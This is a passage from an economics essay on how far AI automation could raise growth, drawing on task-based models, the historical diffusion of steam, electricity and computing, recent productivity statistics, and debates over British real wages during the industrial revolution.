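| Share of output that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.5, if workers and machines move |
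|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| one third (roughly, all work done at a computer) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.25 |
| one half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 | 400 |

The last column shows an effect that much of the debate overlooks. The formula assumes that the workers and machines that used to do the free tasks now do nothing. If they all move to the remaining tasks, those tasks get 1/(1 − s) times as many workers and machines, and output rises by that factor again. Erdil and Besiroglu include this movement when they estimate a hundredfold rise from automating 90 percent of tasks. Without it, the same automation gives a tenfold rise with σ at 0.5. Programmers cannot all become nurses at once, so the smaller figures are better for the first few years and the larger ones for later.

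For software, the gain is small on any of these assumptions. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 forecast, which was early and very low, rests on similar reasoning. He estimated that AI would take over about 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by about 14 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. Acemoglu's calculation is sound if AI can do only what the chatbots of 2023 did, but it does not apply to AI that replaces workers outright.

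The best evidence for weak links comes from computers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) notes that we have about 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. Somebody still has to decide which calculation to run. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose to about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a larger share of their money on it as it became cheaper. This evidence is less informative about AI that does workers' jobs, because past computers mostly helped workers.

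### How much growth came from automation

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have tried to measure what automation did for the American economy. Firms usually replace a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps getting better at the task while workers hardly improve at it. For example, a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing an essay today than in 1950.

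In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. About 35 percent of income went to machines, so their faster improvement added roughly 0.35 × 3.6 = 1.3 points a year to productivity growth. That is slightly more than all of the annual growth in total factor productivity since 1950, so the other sources of growth together added nothing or slightly reduced it.

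They then calculated what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while the machines of that year kept improving. At least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Better machines would have made the tasks already automated extremely cheap, but the other tasks would have held output back.

Nobody has a record of which tasks firms automated in which year, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By this count, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. They call this a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to check that the answers agree.

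The results depend heavily on those answers. If firms automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the effect disappears. The results also depend on σ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. The lost growth falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1, and is 134 percent if σ is 0.5, which means that productivity would have fallen after 1950. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, and that inventors would have improved machines just as fast even if the machines had fewer uses.

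The paper is still a draft. When the two presented the work in February 2026, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) attributed "around half" of past growth to automation. The 87 percent figure dates from the following month. It is plausible that machines improved much faster than people and that firms had to keep finding new uses for them, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

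### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to look ahead, adding a feedback loop in which automation and research speed each other up. One simulation assumes that machines keep improving at the pace of the whole private sector. The other assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have.

| | AI continues the past | Everything improves like computers |
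|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | almost 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | infinite around 2060 |

Neither simulation is a forecast. The fast one starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the American economy's actual rate. The figures are also still changing. Slides for a talk that Jones gave in May 2026 show a later run in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, up from almost 10. Infinite income is again a sign that the formula has stopped working, and it also requires machines to eventually do every task. If 3 percent of tasks always needed people, growth would rise for a while and then fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year.

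Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a single number, and growth explodes if it is above 1. Even the slow simulation is close to that threshold, at 0.95, while the fast one is at 2.06. By their approximate formula, increasing the elasticity σ from 0.3 to 0.5 and changing nothing else would raise the slow simulation's number to about 1.3. The claim that AI will change growth little for fifty years therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured directly.

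Jones takes a middle position. He thinks it is distinctly possible that AI will speed up growth, but he expects weak links to delay most of the gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a commentary on his essay, adds that AI could still change a great deal in that time without much effect on total output, for example in medical research. Jones also warns that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, because one broken link can ruin a chain. A person who used AI to attack the financial system could do great harm long before AI had made anyone much richer.

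### How quickly the last tasks go

In a July 2026 reply to Jones and Tonetti, the blogger at Bayesian Investor says he expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He accepts most of their model and disagrees mainly about robots. He thinks machines that can do general physical work as well as a typical person will arrive around the end of this decade, whereas the slow simulation implies the 2040s or later. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger expects machines to be better than people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that matter for growth. He adds that once the weak links no longer involve human labour, the value of σ in their model hardly matters.

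A simple calculation shows why the timing of automation matters. Suppose σ is 0.5, machines do automated tasks at no cost, and workers move to the tasks that remain. If firms automate 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, which is close to the historical rate, output grows by about 4 percent a year and never speeds up. If they instead automate 1 percent of the original tasks each year, growth accelerates because each step covers a larger share of the tasks that remain. Growth is about 4 percent when half the tasks are left, 21 percent as the automated share rises from 89 to 90 percent, and 56 percent as it rises from 95 to 96 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that the last tasks matter most because they are the last bottlenecks.

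Whether automation will continue at its past pace is therefore one of the main points of disagreement. Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 at the latest, so they contain almost nothing about recent AI. Bayesian Investor relies on METR's tests and similar benchmarks, and asserts that the trend will extend to physical work. The tests support his view for programming and much other computer work, but they are weak evidence about jobs like wiring houses, because automating those would require manufacturing millions of robots with reliable hands.

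Dominic Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions more generally whether the numbers Jones and Tonetti fitted to decades of American data will still hold once AI does much of the work. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier results, which would make new ideas easier to find. Firms would also have strong reasons to aim their research at whatever task was holding them back, whereas in the model new ideas are equally likely to help with any task. Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that people can build. He admits that suggesting changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

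The same doubt applies to σ. Most estimates are based on how firms substituted between capital and labour when wages or prices changed. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 and use it for tasks. Jones and Tonetti answer that these figures are too high for tasks, because some of the substitution they record is automation itself, and substituting between tasks must be harder. Their reasoning is good and favours a σ below most of the estimates, but it concerns the tasks and machines of the past. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, the group Erdil and Besiroglu worked for, lets users choose their own values. Its default σ, according to Tadepalli, is 0.61. If AI makes 95 percent of output free and workers move to the rest, output rises about 70-fold with σ = 0.3 and more than 2,000-fold with σ = 0.61. Even the lower value allows explosive growth if this happens within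 about sixteen years, so σ matters less than how much AI automates and how soon.

### Limits other than labour

Some tasks may stay with people because customers or governments want it that way. Computers have long played better chess than any human, but people still pay to watch human champions. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such preferences cover more than 5 to 10 percent of current work. They take more seriously the possibility that AI systems will be too unreliable to work without human supervision. If a quarter of tasks needed people for this reason and σ were one third, automating the rest would multiply output by eight. Growth would then reach 30 percent a year only if that automation took less than eight years.

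Laws could have a similar effect by requiring a doctor or a judge to approve what AI does. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because a country would gain so much by relaxing them. They cite Britain's bans on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers evaded from the 1780s until the government gave up in the 1840s. But those bans were meant to keep machines away from foreign competitors, not to stop British factories from using them. A government that wanted to protect jobs at home would find its rules easier to enforce, since it can inspect its own hospitals and courts.

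Land and energy set physical limits on growth. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of the habitable land. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold before either ran out, even if people never learned to use them more efficiently. At 30 percent a year, that would take less than 18 years. These limits would allow an explosion but end it fairly soon, unless people found ways around them. Power stations, mines and chip factories could hold growth back much earlier, because they take years to build. China's economy grew by about 15 percent in its best year, and explosive growth would require the whole world's economy to grow twice as fast.

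The Foundation for American Innovation adds that demand could run short if wages shrank. If owners put all their profits into more machines, the foundation expects the result to resemble the empty apartment blocks of China's building boom. But governments can support demand, as they do in recessions, so the objection works better as a warning about who receives the income than as proof that growth must stop.

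Erdil and Besiroglu also consider whether automation could face no barrier but still take a long time. They think this unlikely, because AI has improved quickly and the most valuable tasks would be automated last. But if output rose ten-thousandfold at an even pace over eighty years, growth would be about 12 percent a year, and the world would change beyond recognition without any year of explosive growth.

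## How long new technology takes to raise productivity

Steam, electricity and computing all took decades to raise productivity much. Economists call them general-purpose technologies, because most of the economy eventually used them and they prompted many further inventions. If AI is another, its effect on output may also come late. But the delays have become shorter, and AI may not need the rebuilding that delayed the gains from earlier technologies.

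### Measuring what one technology adds

Growth accounting, the method economists use to calculate total factor productivity, also works for a single technology. A technology raises output per worker when the industry that supplies it becomes more productive, and when firms invest in more of it for each worker. Its yearly contribution is

(industry's share of output × its TFP growth) + (its capital's share of income × growth of that capital per worker)

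Between 1850 and 1870, railways added about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth in British output per worker. Their sales equalled 4 percent of GDP and their total factor productivity grew by 3.5 percent a year, which contributed 0.14 points (0.04 × 3.5). Railway capital earned 2.1 percent of national income and grew by 5.9 percent a year per worker, which contributed the other 0.12 points. In the previous two decades, railway capital per worker had grown by almost 23 percent a year, but railways added only 0.16 points a year because they were still a small part of the economy.

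*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) adds up such estimates for railways, steamships and the engines that drove mills and mines. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) makes a similar estimate for American electricity. Both papers compare their results with published figures for American computing, including software and telecommunications equipment.

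| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to growth per year | Of which spillovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 | not measured |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 | not measured |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 | not measured |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.41 | not measured |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 | not measured |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 0.2 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.98 | 0.7 |
| Computing, US | 1974–1990 | 0.68 | not measured |
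| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 | not measured |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 | not measured |

Spillovers are gains in other industries that a technology makes possible but its suppliers can't charge for. Without them, electricity would have added only about 0.3 points a year in the 1920s. Steam may have had spillovers too. Crediting steam with all the TFP growth in cotton, wool and iron between 1780 and 1860 would add 0.22 points a year, but this is certainly too much, because inventors first built the main textile machines for other sources of power. Price indexes that count a faster computer as more output also raise the computing figures by a little under 0.2 points. Adding the steam spillovers and removing this price effect would mostly eliminate computing's early lead over steam, but not its lead in the late 1990s.

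The method also credits a technology with the growth from all the capital invested in it. The economic historian Robert Fogel objected that without railways, investors would have put their money into something else and earned much the same return. On that view, only the productivity term counts, and steam's contribution at its peak falls from 0.41 to about 0.21 percentage points a year.

The largest figure in the table is the 1.79 percentage points that computing added in its best years. An explosion that raised world growth from 3 to 30 percent a year would add 27 points, fifteen times as much.

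### Why steam's gains came after 1830

James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Sixty years later, British steam engines had a total capacity of about 165,000 horsepower, no more than the country's water wheels, and made up roughly 1.5 percent of Britain's capital stock. Steam power was expensive, costing a Manchester mill about £20 a year per horsepower in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

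Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned about 12.5 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower. High-pressure engines needed 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth. Engineers in Cornwall had used high pressure in the tin mines decades earlier, because coal was very expensive there. Lancashire's mills had cheap coal and needed steady power, so they had little reason to switch until boilers improved in the 1840s. This fits Allen's argument that prices determine which machines people adopt, but it also means Britain's cheap coal slowed the spread of the better engine.

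Fuel mattered even more at sea, where every ton of coal took the place of a ton of cargo. In 1870 steamships could profitably travel about 3,500 miles, and by the 1890s they could reach California or the Far East.

As late as 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any. Crafts estimates that steam had its main effect on productivity about 80 years after Watt's engine. Even at its peak, steam accounted for only about a third of the growth in British output per worker. This helps explain why the national totals rose so gradually during the industrial revolution.

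### Electric motors and the layout of factories

Electricity was useful much sooner, but factories were slow to take advantage of it. *Computer and Dynamo*, by the economist Paul David, uses its history to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. A dynamo is a machine that generates electricity. Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took until the 1920s to reach 50 percent, according to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023).

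In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners placed the machines within reach of the shaft, usually on several floors, in buildings with walls strong enough to support it. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later they used several motors, each driving a group of machines. These changes saved some fuel but changed little about how the work was done.

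The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines on one floor in the order of the work, so materials moved faster and workers carried them less. Buildings could be lighter, and a repair in one department no longer stopped the whole factory.

David's main explanation for the delay is that the old factories still worked, so replacing them was unprofitable. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new ones. Electricity was expensive until about the First World War, when large regional power stations began to sell it more cheaply than most factories could generate it. In the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants, and electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80 percent.

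*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades and then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. David and Wright compared industries that adopted individual motors at different rates and attributed 2.4 points of the yearly growth to the motors. Multiplying this by manufacturing's share of the economy, about 30 percent, gives the 0.7 points of spillovers in the table.

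At the same time, however, war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and hourly wages in industry rose 50 to 70 percent faster than prices over about a decade. Employers chose workers more carefully and kept them longer. David and Wright think the surge came from the technology and these labor changes together, so how long a technology takes to raise productivity may depend partly on unrelated events. Even this surge, one of the strongest on record, raised TFP across the private economy by only about 22 percent in ten years, or 2 percent a year.

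### The Solow paradox and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American output per hour had grown by less than 1.4 percent a year since 1974. From 1996 to 2001 it grew by 2.4 percent a year, an increase David seemed to have foreseen when he compared computers with electricity.

To explain the paradox, some economists had suggested that the statistics missed much of the new output, others that people had expected too much of computers, and others that firms needed time to learn and to make further inventions. David argued in a later paper that a change to a new general-purpose technology is likely to produce all of these effects together. Crafts attributes the paradox mostly to excessive expectations. Computing equipment earned only about 3 percent of national income before 1990, yet it was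 already adding more to growth than steam ever had.

After the boom, American productivity growth fell back to 1.5 percent a year between late 2007 and late 2019, even though computers and the internet kept improving. A technology can take decades to raise growth and then do so for only about ten years.

A new technology can appear to lower productivity at first. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a day, and it assigns ten of them to redesign the work around a new technology. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The ten workers are producing valuable things, such as new procedures and training, but national accounts mostly don't count these as investment. When the ten return to production and the firm makes 120 units a day, measured productivity rises by a third, which overstates the improvement.

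Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper, because a graph of measured productivity dips before it rises. They estimated that counting the hidden investment connected with computers and software would have made American TFP 15.9 percent higher than the official figure at the end of 2017. The history of electric factories makes the idea plausible, but believers can also use it to explain away any weak productivity figure as proof that large gains are coming. Anyone who uses it to defend AI needs separate evidence that firms are reorganising their work.

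### Installation, deployment and shorter delays

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez adds finance to this history. She divides each technological revolution into an installation period and a deployment period, each lasting roughly two or three decades. During installation, investors put large sums into new industries and infrastructure, often until a bubble bursts. During deployment, governments and firms adapt their rules and organisations, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy. The British railway mania and the crashes of 1929 and 2000 fit this pattern well.

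Perez's scheme is based on five revolutions, which she dated in hindsight. It is also unclear where AI fits. If AI is a late part of the computing revolution, as Perez has suggested, it can spread over existing networks and devices. If it is a new revolution, then under the scheme a crash would come first and most of the gains a generation later.

In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) concludes that steam, electricity and computing all had large effects after a delay, which was substantial for steam and electricity. He also thinks the industrial revolution mattered mainly because it introduced a new method of invention, and that AI could provide another such method and become the basis of a fourth industrial revolution. AI could therefore be extremely important even if productivity grows slowly in the early years.

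New technologies seem to be taking less time to raise productivity. Steam took about 80 years from Watt's engine, electricity about 40 from the first power stations, and computing about 25 from the first microprocessor in 1971. Niall Kishtainy, writing for the IMF, infers that societies have become better at using new technology, and expects AI to raise productivity sooner than earlier technologies did, though perhaps without spectacular growth.

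This trend depends on the start date chosen for each technology. If steam begins with Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 and computing with the electronic computers of the 1940s, the delays are about 140 years for steam and 50 for computing. AI is just as hard to date, since one could start with the first research programmes in the 1950s or with ChatGPT in 2022. Three earlier cases are too few to settle which is right.

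### Will AI spread faster?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish four stages: developers build a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. A better model does little to speed up the last two stages, so their forecast does not assume that AI will stop improving. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the cost of the delay is widely known.

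Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate when its maker tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. A hospital that has had this experience will test the next tool for longer. Most American doctors said in a survey that they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent used it to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

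Narayanan and Kapoor also object that people confuse access with use. Fortune (2024) reported a survey of about 5,000 Americans in which 40 percent of adults had used generative AI, compared with 20 percent who used personal computers three years after they went on sale. But most people used AI only occasionally. The researchers' figures implied that AI assisted with 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, it raised productivity by 0.1 to 0.9 percent.

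The case for a faster rise in productivity rests on the differences between AI and electric motors. A factory owner had to buy motors and often put up a new building, whereas an office worker needs only a device and an internet connection to use AI. Someone still has to build data centres and power stations, but the users can rent them. Electrification sped up when factories began to buy power from large stations instead of generating their own, and AI has been sold that way from the start.

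AI already has more than a billion users. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and then took about a year to reach 200 million, as one would expect once the curious had tried it. Growth later sped up again. Another of their examples also suggests that adoption can be fast. Nearly a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on a given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to select the model automatically. OpenAI had removed a barrier for all its users at once by changing its software, which no maker of electric motors could do.

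Finally, AI can help with its own adoption. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, train the staff and suggest how to rearrange the work. An AI system that does a whole job may need hardly any reorganisation, because a firm can give it tasks much as it would a new employee. Garfinkel (2023) similarly argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that general-purpose technologies usually change economies gradually, but that AI could bring a larger change if it ultimately replaces human labour.

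How much this helps depends on the work. Within about four years, AI was doing most of the coding at the leading AI companies, a much shorter delay than electricity's. Programmers can test code quickly, mistakes are usually easy to reverse, and their employers were eager to use AI. Hospitals, however, have to wait for evidence from patients, and software cannot practise medicine until someone licenses it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up tasks that earlier technology had already made fast, while the slow steps remain. Lawyers who can write documents faster may also just send each other more of them.

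Their prediction of decades therefore seems too slow for work done at a computer but reasonable for much other work. It would be most clearly wrong if AI could improve itself and then take over whole jobs. They acknowledge that they are most likely to be wrong about self-improving AI, though in 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere near it.

### What the productivity figures record so far

American productivity, measured as output per hour outside farming, grew at an annualised rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The first estimate was 3.6 percent. An annualised rate shows what growth would be if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so output per hour rose by about 1.2 percent in the three months. It rose by 2.4 percent over the year to that quarter, revised from 2.1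 percent.

The longer averages are more informative:

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak decade and is now close to its average since 1947. AI can explain only part of the recovery, since the period measured began three years before ChatGPT was released. That period also includes the pandemic, when many low-paid workers lost their jobs and average output per hour jumped. Over the past year, productivity fell slightly in manufacturing but rose 5 percent among companies outside finance. These totals don't show how much of the difference is due to AI.

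To separate AI from other causes, economists start by removing the effects of investment and the business cycle. Suppose output per hour grows by 2.4 percent and capital per hour by 3 percent. If capital earns a third of income, the extra capital accounts for 1 percentage point of that growth. If firms are also working their machines and staff harder because demand is strong, that might account for another 0.4 points, leaving 1 point for better technology and organisation of every kind. John Fernald of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco maintains a widely used series that makes these corrections, partly by estimating how hard firms are pushing their staff from changes in working hours.

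The AI boom complicates this calculation because a new data centre counts as output when a company builds it, even if it never makes a profit, just as railway construction counted in Britain in 1847. Strong growth may therefore come from investment in AI before AI makes other work more productive.

Another approach is to ask workers how much time AI saves them. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who ran the 2024 adoption survey, estimated in late 2025 that generative AI saved 1.6 percent of all American working hours. They calculated that it might have raised productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT appeared, or a little under half a percent a year. That annual rate would be close to steam's peak contribution, reached in three years instead of eighty. But saved time raises output only if people use it to produce more, and workers may misjudge how much they save.

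Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of pay and hours. People who used chatbots reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but two years after ChatGPT's release their earnings and recorded hours had hardly changed. This is weak evidence about output, since employers may have kept the gains. The study also covered only chatbots that answered questions. Today's agents can work for hours by themselves, so studies of the earlier tools probably understate what agents can do.

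### Forecasts of AI and forecasts of the economy

AI itself has improved faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

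Todd was also too cautious. He predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found smaller errors over a shorter period. The median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40 percent and the result was 40.7, although the forecast for a test of computer hacking skills was 20 points too low.

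These results should make people less confident that AI won't be able to do something soon, but they are much weaker evidence about productivity. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that the tasks easiest to score in a test are often the least like professional work. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* predicted the technology very accurately but mostly got its effects on society wrong, as he later conceded.

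Revenue is more relevant, because customers have to think AI is worth paying for. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. That is about 0.3 percent of American GDP, although many of the customers are abroad. An industry that small can grow extremely fast and barely affect total output, as cotton did in the eighteenth century.

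### How an explosion would appear in the data

An explosion in growth would show up quickly in ordinary productivity figures, but a small effect would take much longer to detect. Suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, with each year independent of the last. Average growth over n years then has a standard deviation of 1.5/√n. If AI raised annual growth by half a point, it would take 36 years for the increase to reach twice that standard deviation. If AI raised it by a full point, it would take nine years. A rise of 27 points would be obvious within a year, even after large revisions to the figures.

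The current figures therefore show that explosive growth has not begun in the United States. They do not rule out its beginning within a few years, because a small industry can become large quickly if its output keeps multiplying. If AI companies supplied 0.3 percent of output and tripled their output every year, while everything else stayed the same, they would add about 0.6 percentage points to growth in the first year and 1.8 in the second, which would be easy to mistake for a normal recovery. They would then add about 5.3 points in the third year and 15 in the fourth.

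Few industries triple four years in a row, and some of AI's revenue replaces spending on other things. Falling prices also make it hard for a technology's share of the economy to keep rising, because other essential tasks come to limit output, as they did with computing. A steady rise in AI's share of income despite falling prices would be an earlier sign of an economic explosion than the productivity figures.

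## Who gained from industrialisation, and when

If AI's share of income rises, its owners could become much richer while most people gain little. People who expect everyone to benefit often point out that industrialisation eventually made everyone richer. In Britain, real wages (wages adjusted for inflation) more than doubled between 1840 and 1900. Historians disagree about what happened to real wages in the seventy years before 1840, which was longer than most people lived.

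### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that industrialists "grow rich on the misery of the mass of wage earners". In *Engels’ pause*, Allen (2009) argued that this was largely true of the early nineteenth century. Output per worker rose by 46 percent from 1780 to 1840, but real wages rose by only 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

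| Period | Growth of output per worker, per year | Growth of real wages, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

According to Allen's figures, profits rose from about 20 percent of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40 percent in the mid-nineteenth. Labour's share fell from about 60 percent to about half, and the annual return on capital rose from about 10 percent to more than 20 percent.

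Nobody at the time recorded total profits, so Allen subtracted wages and rents from national income and counted the rest as profit. Any error in the wage figures therefore causes an equal and opposite error in profits. If labour's true share of national income was 55 percent when Allen's figures give 50, the profit share was 5 points lower than he estimated.

Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to a shortage of capital. New methods let each worker do the work of several, but those workers needed mills, machines and houses, and in most trades extra labour could hardly replace missing equipment. Because capital was scarce, its owners earned high returns. Workers saved almost nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6 percent of national income in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. By the middle of the century there was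 enough capital for wages to rise with productivity. Allen notes that this happened around the time Marx and Engels published the *Manifesto*, which predicted that workers would only get poorer.

Allen fitted his model to the income shares in 1770 and 1860, and it then reproduced the timing of the changes between those years. That is some evidence for his explanation, but other historians dispute the shares he started from.

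### How historians measure real wages

Historians build a real wage series by dividing money wages by the cost of what workers bought. They need records of pay in many occupations, the number of people in each, and the prices of food, rent, fuel and clothing. They also have to decide how much weight to give each price. Suppose pay rises by 50 percent, food prices by 60 percent and other prices by 10 percent. If food makes up 60 percent of a family's spending, the cost of living rises by 40 percent and the real wage by 7 percent. If food makes up half, the real wage rises by 11 percent.

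Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, lists several estimates for the same sixty years:

| Series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen's revision of Feinstein | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

In Clark's figures, real wages kept up with output per worker, which Crafts calculated rose by about 38 percent. Clark's result depends mainly on his use of a different price index. Allen accepted some of Clark's price data and rejected the rest. His combined index was much closer to Feinstein's, and he found a milder pause in wage growth even with Clark's prices. Feinstein also allowed for unemployment, the number of children each worker supported and the cost of living in towns, and concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15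 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

Another uncertainty is how many days people worked. Most earlier series multiply a day's pay by 250 days, for medieval and industrial workers alike. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided this assumption by collecting 6,800 payments to men hired by the year and adding the value of their board and lodging. They calculated how many days a day labourer would have had to work to earn as much. This number rose from fewer than 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the industrial revolution.

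This method assumes that men could move freely between yearly and daily work, so that both paid about the same over a year. If so, incomes grew more than day wages did, but partly because people worked more. A labourer on two shillings a day who goes from working 250 days a year to 300 raises his income from £25 to £30. That is a 20 percent increase, but he loses fifty days of rest and his daily wage is unchanged.

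These series contain little information about women and children. The Financial Times article *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* describes research by Benjamin Schneider on hand spinners. In little more than fifty years, machines eliminated work that had employed almost one in six women and children, or 8 percent of the whole population. Many of these women found only seasonal farm work, and some found none. If a man's weekly pay rises from 10 to 12 shillings while his wife loses 3 shillings from spinning, a series of men's wages shows a 20 percent gain even though the family is poorer. In mill towns, where factories hired many women and children, men's wages could instead understate a family's gains.

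### Did labour's share fall?

Workers can fall behind in what they can buy without receiving a smaller share of national income. To measure living standards, one divides wages by the prices of what workers buy. To measure labour's share, one has to divide them by the prices of what the economy produces:

labour's share = (money wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker

Allen did not have a good annual price index for British output in 2009, but Crafts was able to use the one Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015. Between 1800 and 1840, output per worker rose by 26 percent, and wages measured in British output rose by 34 percent. Labour's share therefore rose from 55.8 percent to about 59 percent (55.8 × 1.34/1.26). Over the same period, workers could buy only 16 percent more with their wages.

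The difference comes from cotton. Mechanisation made cloth very cheap, which lowered the average price of British output, but British workers spent most of their money on food. Much of the cloth went abroad. In 1840 a given quantity of British exports bought only about 56 percent as many imports as in 1801, so foreign customers received a large part of the gain from British machinery.

| Share of national income | 1770 | 1800 | 1840 | 1860 |
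|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour, Allen | 56.5% | 55.8% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Labour, Crafts | 61.0% | 55.8% | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| Capital, Allen | 21.8% | 25.9% | 38.5% | 47.1% |
| Capital, Crafts | 17.2% | 25.9% | 28.3% | 31.3% |

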